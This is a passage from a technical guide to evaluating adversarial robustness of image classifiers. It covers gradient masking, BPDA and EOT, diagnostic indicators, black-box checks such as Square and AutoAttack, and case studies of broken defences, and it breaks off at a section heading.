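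A classifier defended by random resizing and padding had 32.8% accuracy under the designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns. The designers had dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. The study found that their attack overfitted to the fixed set, and that EOT over the full range of patterns lowered accuracy to 0%.

EOT isn't enough if the defence is both random and non-differentiable. Suppose the rounding model first adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. At 0.42, it now outputs 0.5 on 20% of runs and 0.4 on the rest, for an average of 0.42. The average output equals the input in general, so the average loss has a slope of one. But each run still has a slope of zero, so averaging the slopes also gives zero. The equation above doesn't hold here because it requires every run to be differentiable. The attacker has to apply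 BPDA within each run and then average the gradients, as the study did for two of the input transformations.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence that processes an image in a long loop acts like an extremely deep network, and its gradient is a product of slopes from every stage. With 50 stages, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵ if each slope is 0.5 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2. PGD uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, but numerical errors can make the sign wrong or turn the component into zero.

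An attack with no limit on how much it can alter the input should always succeed, so running one often exposes this problem. The Defense-GAN paper reports such an attack, run through the defense's full loop, that fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.

One repair is reparameterisation. If g is the defence's loop, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

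$$g(h(z)) = h(z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad L(\theta, g(h(z)), y) = L(\theta, h(z), y)$$

The attacker then searches over z and never has to differentiate the loop. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image of a digit. The defense replaces each input with the closest image the generator can produce. The study searched for a z whose image was close to the original but misclassified, and always found one. The average alteration was about 1.5 times the size needed to fool the undefended network.

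But these images didn't fool the real defence, because its imperfect search for the closest image moved them and they stopped being adversarial. The study then used BPDA, which left 55% accuracy, the only partial break among the seven. Reparameterisation works only if h(z) passes through the defence unchanged, which an attacker can check by running the defence on h(z). PixelDefend has a similar loop, and BPDA alone lowered its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

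Diffusion purification is a newer family of defences that add noise to an image and then use a generative model to remove it over dozens of steps. These defences are random and deep, and differentiating them takes a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that the paper introducing DiffPure, a well-known example, approximated the defence's gradient because the full computation needed too much memory, and that later researchers judged the approximation flawed. One follow-up attack still didn't compute the full gradient. Another did, by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, but it used too few steps or random draws.

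In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), AutoAttack succeeded less often than PGD with EOT, although evaluators usually treat AutoAttack as the stronger test. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the difficulty of attacking these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. An attack's reputation on ordinary networks is therefore a poor guide to which attack should succeed more often against them.

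### Masking that nobody designed

Training alone can mask gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied networks trained with differential privacy, which protects the training data by limiting each example's influence and adding noise. In three networks with masked gradients, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. PGD stopped improving as its number of steps or its budget grew.

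Boenisch and colleagues also count a black-box attack matching or beating PGD as a sign of masking. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the black-box attack had an ℓ2 budget and PGD had a max-norm budget, so each was allowed some perturbations that the other was not. The plateaus and zero gradients are stronger evidence of masking.

### Too few steps, wrong step sizes and bugs

An attack can fail even with good gradients. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated seven flawed evaluations for *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), including one of the ensemble defence from the earlier example. The original attack took ten steps of 0.003, which cover at most 0.030 of the 0.031 budget. PGD started at the original image therefore can't quite reach the edge of the budget, which FGSM reaches in one step. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

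The number of steps times the step size should be at least twice the budget, so that PGD can cross from one edge of the allowed region to the other after a random start. It usually needs to be much more, because PGD rarely moves in a straight line. Too short a path can let FGSM beat PGD. It also makes accuracy level off as the budget grows, because the attack can't reach the added space. Steps that are too large can also weaken the attack, since PGD may jump back and forth over the adversarial examples.

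Two of the other evaluations used a version of PGD that left out the sign operation, so each step was proportional to the gradient. The gradients were tiny, so the attack barely changed the inputs. Restoring the usual step size and making other repairs lowered accuracy from 77% to 1% on one defence and from 75% to 3% on the other.

PGD can also lose a success by returning only its last image, as described earlier. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. In one evaluation, PGD found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the images.

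### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned these faults into six automatic tests, which they call indicators. Two of them need a formula. To test whether the loss is too jagged to follow, they compute it at the input (L₀) and at s = 100 random points within a radius of 0.001 (L₁ to L_s):

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

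To test whether the attack stopped too early, they record the best loss found so far at each of its n steps, written L̂, and compute the share of the total improvement that came in the last k = 10:

$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

| Indicator | Signals a failure when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | BPDA |
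| Unstable predictions | V(x) is at least 10% | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | D(x) is at least 1% | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no budget limit | Change the loss |

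In the main tests, the two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators, while all seven flawed evaluations triggered at least one. V(x) averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on the two defences with jagged or random losses, and at most about 0.03 on the others. Repairing the seven flawed evaluations lowered accuracy to between 0% and 9% in each.

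These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers mostly chose defences they already knew were broken and set the two thresholds on the same models. Each evaluation also used only 100 images.

No single indicator would have been enough. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network to be extremely confident, scored zero on both V(x) and D(x) because its loss was completely flat. Only the zero gradient and the unlimited attack revealed the problem. An attack that used the network's raw scores then lowered its accuracy from 95% to 1%.

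RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, automatically checks for hardness inversion instead. It flags an evaluation if the model's accuracy is lower under Square, a black-box attack, than under the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues object that this check can miss flawed evaluations and that black-box attacks take a lot of computation, while their indicators need only the gradient attack. But an inversion, unlike an indicator, proves that the reported accuracy is too high.

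They tested six further models with no budget limit. Their attacks failed on two to ten of the ten images per model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Yet an unlimited PGD attack by another researcher, described below, reduced accuracy to 0% on models from three of the same papers. An attack can get stuck far from the original image without having missed an adversarial example close to it, so this indicator is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how wrong the evaluation is.

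### Measuring how masked a model is

Gomes (2022) tried to measure the degree of gradient masking in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. He tested five metrics on 25 CIFAR-10 models: three undefended models, six that he judged to be masking their gradients, and 16 defended models that showed no clear signs of masking. Three of the metrics use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

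- **Gradient norm** is the average length of the loss gradient.
- **FGSM–PGD similarity** is the cosine similarity between the alterations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image.
- **PGD collinearity** is the average cosine similarity between PGD's alterations at consecutive steps.
- **Linearisation error** is the relative error in predicting the score of the model's chosen class at an altered image from its value and slope at the original.
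- **Robustness information** compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest point where the label changes, as estimated by an attack called DeepFool.

The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group, using a budget of 8/255 where the metric needs one.

| Metric | Masked (6) | Defended, not masked (16) | Undefended (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
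| FGSM–PGD similarity | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.1–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

FGSM–PGD similarity, PGD collinearity and linearisation error all separate the masked models from the other defended ones without overlap. Gradient norm misses two masked models, and robustness information does worst. Gomes recommends the similarity and collinearity metrics.

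None of them separates masked models from undefended ones. An undefended network's loss also curves sharply, so FGSM and PGD perturb the input in different directions even though PGD breaks the network completely. A low similarity score is therefore a warning sign only if the model resists PGD.

The labels are also partly circular, because Gomes identified masked models largely by the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. A metric that compares FGSM with PGD is therefore likely to match those labels. He adds that scores depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust model for comparison.

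The metrics would also fail on the rounding example. Its gradient norm is zero, which looks better than any score in the table. FGSM and PGD both leave the input unchanged, so the cosine similarity between their perturbations is undefined. The metrics suit networks whose gradients are nonzero but point the wrong way, so an evaluator should rule out zero gradients before using these metrics.

### A debugging order

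*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that no single procedure for gradient masking covers deterministic models, random ones and newer kinds of system, but evaluators can still follow a sensible order. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 51 published implementations of defences in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, run FGSM, then run PGD. The best model completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 implementations. Newer models would probably do better, but the counts show where an attack can fail. Most failures came before the PGD stage, so it makes sense to check the gradients before adjusting PGD.

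An inversion makes the cause easier to find, because every inverted input comes with an adversarial example that the stronger attack should have found. About ten of these inputs are enough to start with.

1. **Check that the gradients are non-zero.** Compute the gradient at each input and at a few random points within the budget, and count the entries that are zero, infinite or missing. Then compare the slope in some random directions with the actual change in loss after a small move each way. *DRIFT* did this with moves of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and found close agreement, which its designers took as evidence that the gradients weren't masked. Agreement only shows that the gradients are right locally. In the rounding example, the gradient and all three measured changes would be zero, so they would agree perfectly.

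2. **Plot the loss against the number of steps.** A loss that is still rising at the end calls for more steps. A flat line suggests a zero or vanishing gradient, and a jagged one suggests randomness or steps that are too large. Mark every step at which the model gets the image wrong. If there are any and the attack still reports failure, it is returning the wrong image.

3. **Fix the randomness.** Use the same random choices for every step and for the final test. If the attack now works, the original version needs EOT or more draws. If it still fails, the randomness isn't the only problem.

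4. **Remove components one at a time.** Attack the network without its defence first. If it is an ordinary undefended network, accuracy should fall to about zero, and if it doesn't, the attack code is probably faulty. Then put the components back one by one. The component that makes the attack fail is either masking the gradient or really making the model more robust, and BPDA on that component can help tell which.

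5. **Plot a slice of the loss surface.** Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction. It rose quickly and stayed high for undefended networks, and rose slowly for robust ones. For masked ones, it shot up close to the image and then fell steeply, so a full FGSM step overshot the peak. For an inverted input, also plot the loss along the straight line from the original to the weaker attack's adversarial example. With a max-norm or ℓ2 budget, the whole line is within the budget. A flat stretch followed by a jump points to shattered gradients, as between 0.42 and 0.47 in the rounding example. A dip on the way means that PGD may be getting stuck, so it needs more random starts or a different loss. If the loss rises smoothly all the way, PGD should have had an easy route, and a bug is more likely.

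6. **Repair the cause.** Change one thing at a time where possible, so that it is clear which change mattered. Defences often need several repairs. For a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients over 2,000 random points near the image, took more steps and returned the best image found.

7. **Run both attacks again.** Use the same inputs and budget as before, and compare the results input by input. The repaired attack should break the inputs that only the weaker attack broke before. If it misses some of them, go back to step 1 with those. On the network in step 6, the repairs lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still signalled a failure on some images, so even 9% may be too high.

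## Comparing white-box with black-box attacks

Comparing a white-box attack with a weak black-box attack won't reveal an inversion. Suppose a white-box attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy, and a black-box attack with 50 queries per image leaves it with 85%. The white-box attack is stronger, as expected, but almost any white-box attack would have beaten such a weak black-box attack, so the black-box attack needs as much care as the white-box one.

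### Choosing the attacks

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues call for a gradient-free attack, a label-only attack and a transfer attack, and suggest random noise as an extra test. Each attack fails for different reasons, so a defence that stops one may not stop the others.

| Attack | Examples | Model runs per image | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | SPSA, NES, Square | 5,000 for a first pass, then more | Thresholded scores, randomness |
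| Label-only | Boundary Attack | 100,000 or more | Too few queries, randomness |
| Transfer | PGD on a substitute | One per substitute | A substitute unlike the target |
| Random noise | Random changes within the budget | 10,000 or more | Adversarial examples that are very rare |

Label-only attacks are slow but hard to block by accident. If a defence thresholds its scores, small changes to the image no longer change the scores, so a score-based attack can't use them to guide its search. This doesn't affect a label-only attack, which doesn't use the scores. The Boundary Attack, for example, tries random moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and keeps those that bring it closer to the original image. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds changes about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

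Computing time is the only limit on how many queries the black-box attack can use in this comparison. A real attacker might have to stop after 1,000 queries, but the comparison tests the white-box attack, which assumes the attacker has a copy of the model and can query it freely. A sensible plan is to run a score-based attack with 5,000 queries on every image that the white-box attack failed to break, then a much longer attack on about a hundred of the images that remain unbroken. If doubling the number of queries breaks more images, the attack hasn't finished. The query limit matters only when the black-box attack fails, because a success is equally strong evidence however many queries it took.

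The hard part of a transfer attack is choosing the substitute network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a second network with the same architecture isn't necessarily a good substitute, because networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. They estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

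Transfer attacks become much stronger when the substitute closely matches the target but lacks the part that interferes with white-box attacks. If a defence adds layers to an ordinary network, Carlini and colleagues suggest building the adversarial images on that network without the added layers. They also recommend trying an adversarially trained substitute, and images that fool several substitutes at once. The images should fool the substitute with high confidence, since borderline ones are less likely to fool the target.

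A substitute made from the target's own weights requires white-box access, so a transfer attack built on it is a white-box attack. If it beats the direct attack, the result isn't a hardness inversion in the strict sense, because both attackers know the same things. It still proves that the accuracy measured under the direct attack is too high as an estimate of the model's robustness, just as it would if FGSM beat PGD.

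For each input, the evaluator should record whether the model was right before the attack, whether each attack broke the input, how large the perturbation was and how many queries the black-box attack made before its first success. The query counts help rank the inputs that only the black-box attack broke. If Square breaks an image on its 40th query, adversarial examples are probably plentiful around it and the white-box attack has a serious problem. A success on query 90,000 may only mean that the white-box attack needs a few more random starts. Carlini and colleagues expect a sound evaluation to have very few inputs on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails.

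### Estimating a gradient from scores

A black-box attacker who can read the model's scores can calculate the loss and estimate its gradient by changing one colour value at a time. For each value, the attacker measures the loss with the value raised by a small amount δ and again with it lowered by δ, then divides the difference by 2δ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries.

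SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues proposed for testing defences, changes every value at once. The attacker tosses a coin for each value to get a list v of +1s and −1s, then makes two queries:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + \delta v) - L(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

Suppose the loss is close to linear near x, with true slopes g. The fraction then equals the sum of gₖvₖ over all the colour values. Multiplying by vⱼ gives the estimate for value j:

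$$\hat g_j = g_j + \sum_{k \ne j} g_k v_k v_j$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. Each term in the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum averages to zero over many coin tosses. The attacker repeats the two queries m times with fresh tosses, averages the estimates and uses the result in PGD in place of the gradient.

The estimate can be very noisy. If all n slopes have the same magnitude, the noise in each averaged entry is about √(n/m) times that magnitude. With 3,072 values and 16 repetitions, the noise is 14 times as large as the slope, and the estimate has the right sign only about 53% of the time. Such a step still raises a linear loss by about 6% as much as a step with every sign right, and it takes 32 queries instead of 6,144. For the same number of queries, many noisy steps can therefore achieve more than a few exact ones, but an attack that combines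 few repetitions with few steps will be very weak. The SPSA test in the kernel-machine study described earlier may have had this weakness.

δ also has to be large enough for the test changes to reach past a flat stretch in the loss, as in the rounding example. SPSA can then work on a loss where ordinary gradients fail, though Carlini and colleagues warn that its many settings can be hard to tune.

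Square is a random search that doesn't estimate gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that estimating gradients from random noise takes many queries, particularly on images. Their attack changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it helps, so unlike plain random sampling, it builds on every improvement.

### AutoAttack and its warnings

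Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined Square with three gradient attacks to make AutoAttack. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the parts:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** is the same attack with a loss based on differences between raw scores.
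- **FAB** looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
- **Square** is the only black-box part, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image in the standard settings.

AutoAttack's settings are all fixed, so evaluators can run it on a new classifier without tuning the attack. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper. This record helps explain AutoAttack's popularity, but its fixed settings aren't adapted to any particular defence.

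AutoAttack can report the accuracy remaining after each of its attacks in turn, with Square last. The drop at Square is the share of images that Square broke and all the gradient attacks missed. These are the inverted inputs, so the evaluator can get their share without running anything else. Readers can't see this number if a paper gives only the final accuracy.

Since September 2021, AutoAttack has also automatically checked for cases where its standard version might be unsuitable. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, adds the inversion flag described earlier. The individual results are still worth reading, because a user can miss a warning or make the evaluation worse by following it.

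According to Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, AutoAttack prints an easily missed warning when it detects a randomised model, suggesting a special version for such models. That version runs only APGD, with EOT over 20 gradient estimates and a single restart. It leaves out Square, so it can't reveal an inversion between white-box and black-box attacks. An evaluator who uses it should run Square separately, as Boytsov and colleagues did.

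### k-Winners-Take-All

Some defences are designed to make gradients useless. k-Winners-Take-All replaces the activation function in each layer with one that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are in the top k, which makes the output jump. The network in step 6 of the debugging order was of this kind.

The designers tested two networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Each network kept a tenth of the values in each layer. They reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their black-box test relied on transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed and considered the lack of score-based and label-only attacks the evaluation's biggest weakness.

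The designers' white-box results also suggest, though less obviously, that their max-norm attacks were doing badly. Some of their other attacks minimised the ℓ2 size of the alteration, although the budget was in the max norm. Because these attacks optimised the wrong norm, they should have left accuracy much higher than the max-norm attacks did. They did leave it higher, but often by only a few points.

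Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction for changes of up to 0.1% of the input. It was roughly constant over short stretches, with sudden jumps between them. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus contains no information about the jumps at its edges.

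They solved this by estimating the slope over a much wider area. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the results of 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the whole budget. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives far more robustness than 0.16%, so the defence had undone most of that training's benefit. The attack ran the model about two million times per image, 400 times Square's standard limit, so a short black-box test might well have missed the problem.

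It isn't entirely clear whether this was a black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as estimating gradients from differences in the model's output, but their formula averages the model's own gradients at the noisy points. The two methods aren't equivalent on a model whose output jumps, because averaging gradients can't help if they are all zero, as in the rounding example. The gradients of a k-Winners-Take-All network aren't all zero between jumps, so averaging them can also work, as it did for Pintor and colleagues.

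The defence fails whether or not the attack used gradients, but the result is an inversion only if the attack used scores alone. In that case, a black-box attack beat the designers' white-box attack on the adversarially trained network by almost 50 points. If the attack used gradients, it was a better white-box attack.

### A differentiable front end that hides its gradients

k-Winners-Take-All at least has an obvious suspect. The models that Boytsov and colleagues built have none. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary image classifier. The front end is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, a shortcut that usually helps gradients pass through a network. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, with a tiny learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The trained front end changes images very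 little, and the model's accuracy on unaltered images stays about the same.

They attacked these models with PGD, Square and zero-order PGD, which estimates the gradient by changing small groups of pixels and measuring how the loss changes. They also used a version of BPDA that ignores the front end when computing gradients. To see whether randomness would hinder the black-box attacks, they built ensembles of three networks that answer each query with one network chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-18 models on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The 99% confidence intervals extend up to 6 percentage points either way.

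| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | Not run |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | Not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The check works very well on a single network. Adding the front end raises accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% but leaves it at 1% under Square, so the front end hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The inversion is 87 points, almost all of the error. AutoAttack's gradient attacks do little better than PGD, leaving accuracy at 75%.

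The ensemble without front ends shows why black-box attacks need a separate test. PGD breaks almost every image, but Square leaves 76% unbroken. Square keeps a change to the image if the loss improves, and here the loss may have changed only because a different network processed the query. Carlini and colleagues had already identified randomised models as the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks.

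When the ensemble also has front ends, no attack in the standard set works well. There is still an inversion, since Square beats PGD by 15 points and zero-order PGD beats PGD by 25. But BPDA leaves only 3% accuracy, so PGD overestimates robust accuracy by at least 86 points, far more than either gap.

The inversion almost disappears if the classifiers have had adversarial training as well. Boytsov and colleagues report AutoAttack's running accuracy for models trained at a budget of 2/255 and attacked at 8/255:

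| Model | No attack | After gradient attacks | After Square | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

On the single network, Square broke 51.4% of the images after every gradient attack had failed on them. On the ensemble, it broke another 1.6%, or eight images out of 500. A randomised model could get eight images wrong by luck, so a reviewer might reasonably dismiss them. But a transfer attack cut the ensemble's accuracy to 18%, so its true robust accuracy can't be much higher. The transfer attack's images were made using the classifier without the front end, and they worked on the full model because the front end barely changes its input.

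An undefended model is a useful control for the black-box attack. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, Boytsov and colleagues tested a vision transformer (another standard type of image classifier) at a budget of 4/255. Zero-order PGD left accuracy at 62% with the front end and 60% without it, while ordinary PGD left 0% without it. Zero-order PGD was too weak for images of that size, so the 62% is not evidence of robustness. Square left 21% with the front end and 18% without it. Randomness didn't always stop Square, which did about as well on the ImageNet ensembles without front ends as on single networks.

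Other checks gave mixed results. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients through some of their models and found no infinite or missing values, and only 10–30% of the entries were close to zero, so the first step of the debugging order might not have revealed a problem. But accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it did not reach zero in the unlimited-budget test.

These models could have scored misleadingly well on a leaderboard. An ensemble of three vision transformers with front ends kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks with EOT, followed by Square, while the best RobustBench entry at the time had 71.1%. BPDA lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on one themselves. They can do so by accident if they leave a network in training mode, which randomly switches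 off parts of some types of network.

AutoAttack fails when an ensemble combines randomness with masked gradients, but it can work against a random ensemble without masked gradients. Boytsov and colleagues also built a random ensemble from three different types of adversarially trained network, with no front ends. PGD without EOT left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 29%, about the same as the average when PGD attacked the three networks separately.

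### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them into one network. It takes class scores from each of several layers and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. They reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

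They had another reason to think the gradients were sound. Starting from a blank image with no limit on the changes, an attack targeting "cat" produced a picture with cat-like features. That would seem unlikely if masked gradients had misdirected the attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and found severe gradient masking. Part of the masking came from the defence's randomness, which made the loss extremely spiky, and the rest came from CrossMax.

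CrossMax takes the raw score z for each layer i and class c and works in three steps:

$$a_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}, \qquad b_{ic} = a_{ic} - \max_{i'} a_{i'c}$$

$$\text{output}_c = \text{third-highest of } b_{1c}, b_{2c}, b_{3c}, \ldots$$

The first step sets the top class in every layer to zero. The second subtracts each class's highest value in any layer, and the last picks the third-highest of the remaining values. This is meant to prevent a few fooled layers from determining the answer.

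An invented example shows how this affects an attacker. Five layers classify a photograph of a cat, and each gives "cat" the highest score. The values for "cat" are therefore all zero after the first step, and its output is 0 under both CrossMax and the plain mean. The table shows the values for "dog" after the first step, along with its CrossMax output and plain mean.

| Scores for "dog" | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | CrossMax | Mean |
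|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −4 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −5 | −2 | −4 |
| All layers raised by 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −5 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| Only layer 3 raised by 1 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −6 | −5 | −3 | −3.8 |

If the attacker raises every layer's score for "dog" by the same amount, the CrossMax output doesn't change, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Raising the score in layer 3 alone lowers the output for "dog". Following the gradient therefore lowers layer 3's score for "dog", which is the opposite of what a successful attack needs. Layers 2, 4 and 5 have no influence on the output until the ranking changes. When the mean replaces CrossMax, raising the score for "dog" in any layer raises the output for "dog". Once every layer scores "dog" highest, the CrossMax output for "dog" is 0 and the output for "cat" is normally lower, so the real defence also misclassifies the image.

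Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean, built adversarial examples on the modified model and tried them on the real defence. Easily beating the modified model would not by itself have shown whether CrossMax provided the robustness or hid the adversarial examples. Because many of the images also fooled the real defence, they concluded that CrossMax was masking the gradient.

The table gives the accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, followed by the standard deviation. The indented rows add one change at a time to the attack above them.

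| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% ± 2.3 | 47.9% ± 2.7 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% ± 2.0 | 34.6% ± 4.0 |
| – with transfer from the mean version | 32.6% ± 1.9 | 22.2% ± 2.1 |
| – with EOT | 27.5% ± 2.3 | 19.5% ± 1.5 |
| – with more draws and steps and a new loss | 11.3% ± 2.5 | 13.8% ± 2.1 |
| APGD with transfer and EOT, fully tuned | 13.8% ± 2.5 | 15.9% ± 1.7 |
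| Best of both attacks | 10.9% ± 2.4 | 13.6% ± 1.4 |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues think this was because PGD's 500 steps helped it cope with the randomness. AutoAttack is usually the stronger test, so this reversal alone was a reason to investigate. The full attack showed that AutoAttack's robustness figures were about 51 points too high on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

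The modified model used the real model's weights, so the transfer attack was a white-box attack and its higher success rate isn't a strict hardness inversion. The comparison still shows that the direct attack was badly run. An attacker who could only send queries would have needed to train a substitute and might have done much worse, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable the defence is to attackers without access to the weights.

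The standard deviations come from repeating the attacks on a randomised model. They don't cover the uncertainty from testing only 100 images, which adds a standard error of about 3 points when accuracy is near 11% and 5 points when it is near 62%. This doesn't threaten the main result, but it makes the gap between 11.3% and 10.9% meaningless. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the model had misclassified before the attack. That would be pointless with a deterministic model, but a randomised one might classify the same image correctly the next time.

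The cat-like pictures turned out to be poor evidence, because an attack can make steady progress over long distances when its changes are unlimited, yet get stuck when a budget keeps it close to the original image. This defence would have passed the unlimited-budget test, even though the same test correctly detected a problem with the front-end models.

The attackers also made a serious mistake. An earlier version of the report, by four of its authors, gave incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a colour value could move by 80 levels out of 255 instead of 8. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug.

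The corrected version uses the proper budget and adds results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had evaluated the defence separately. The figures in the table come from this version. The two groups' attacks ended within about 3 points of each other on both datasets, which makes another large error less likely. Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from the corrected PGD attack to disk, and a separate script tested them against the original data and defence.

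## Comparing untargeted with targeted attacks

Untargeted and targeted attackers can have the same knowledge and budget and differ only in what they count as success, whereas white-box and black-box attackers differ in what they know.

### Which attack should win

Suppose a targeted attacker wants the model to label a photograph of a cat "dog", while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label. An altered image labeled "dog" satisfies both attackers, but one labeled "truck" satisfies only the untargeted attacker. The untargeted attack should therefore leave the model with lower robust accuracy. If a targeted attack leaves it lower still, the result is a hardness inversion.

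Targeted attacks normally succeed less often than untargeted ones. Readers often expect the opposite, partly because of how researchers use the word "powerful". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. This makes sense if it means that forcing a chosen label is the greater achievement. But a reader who takes it to mean that the untargeted attacker can do less will mistake the normal result for an inversion.

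Papers that propose attacks tend to report targeted results, and papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted ones. Tramèr and colleagues explain that each side reports the stronger result for its purpose. An attack that can force a chosen wrong label can also cause an error, and a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

The relation between the two goals is exact. Let d_t(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model give input x the label t, and d(x) the size of the smallest change that causes any error. Then

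$$d(x) = \min_{t \ne y} d_t(x)$$

where y is the correct label. A perfect untargeted attack would do exactly as well as perfect targeted attacks on all the wrong classes together, and at least as well as a perfect attack on any one of them.

How much a targeted attack must change an input depends heavily on the target. When Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 MNIST digits with their best method, the average ℓ2 size of the change was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. An evaluator who tries only one random target is therefore running a fairly weak attack, which may fail to reveal that an untargeted attack is working badly.

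### Two measures of success

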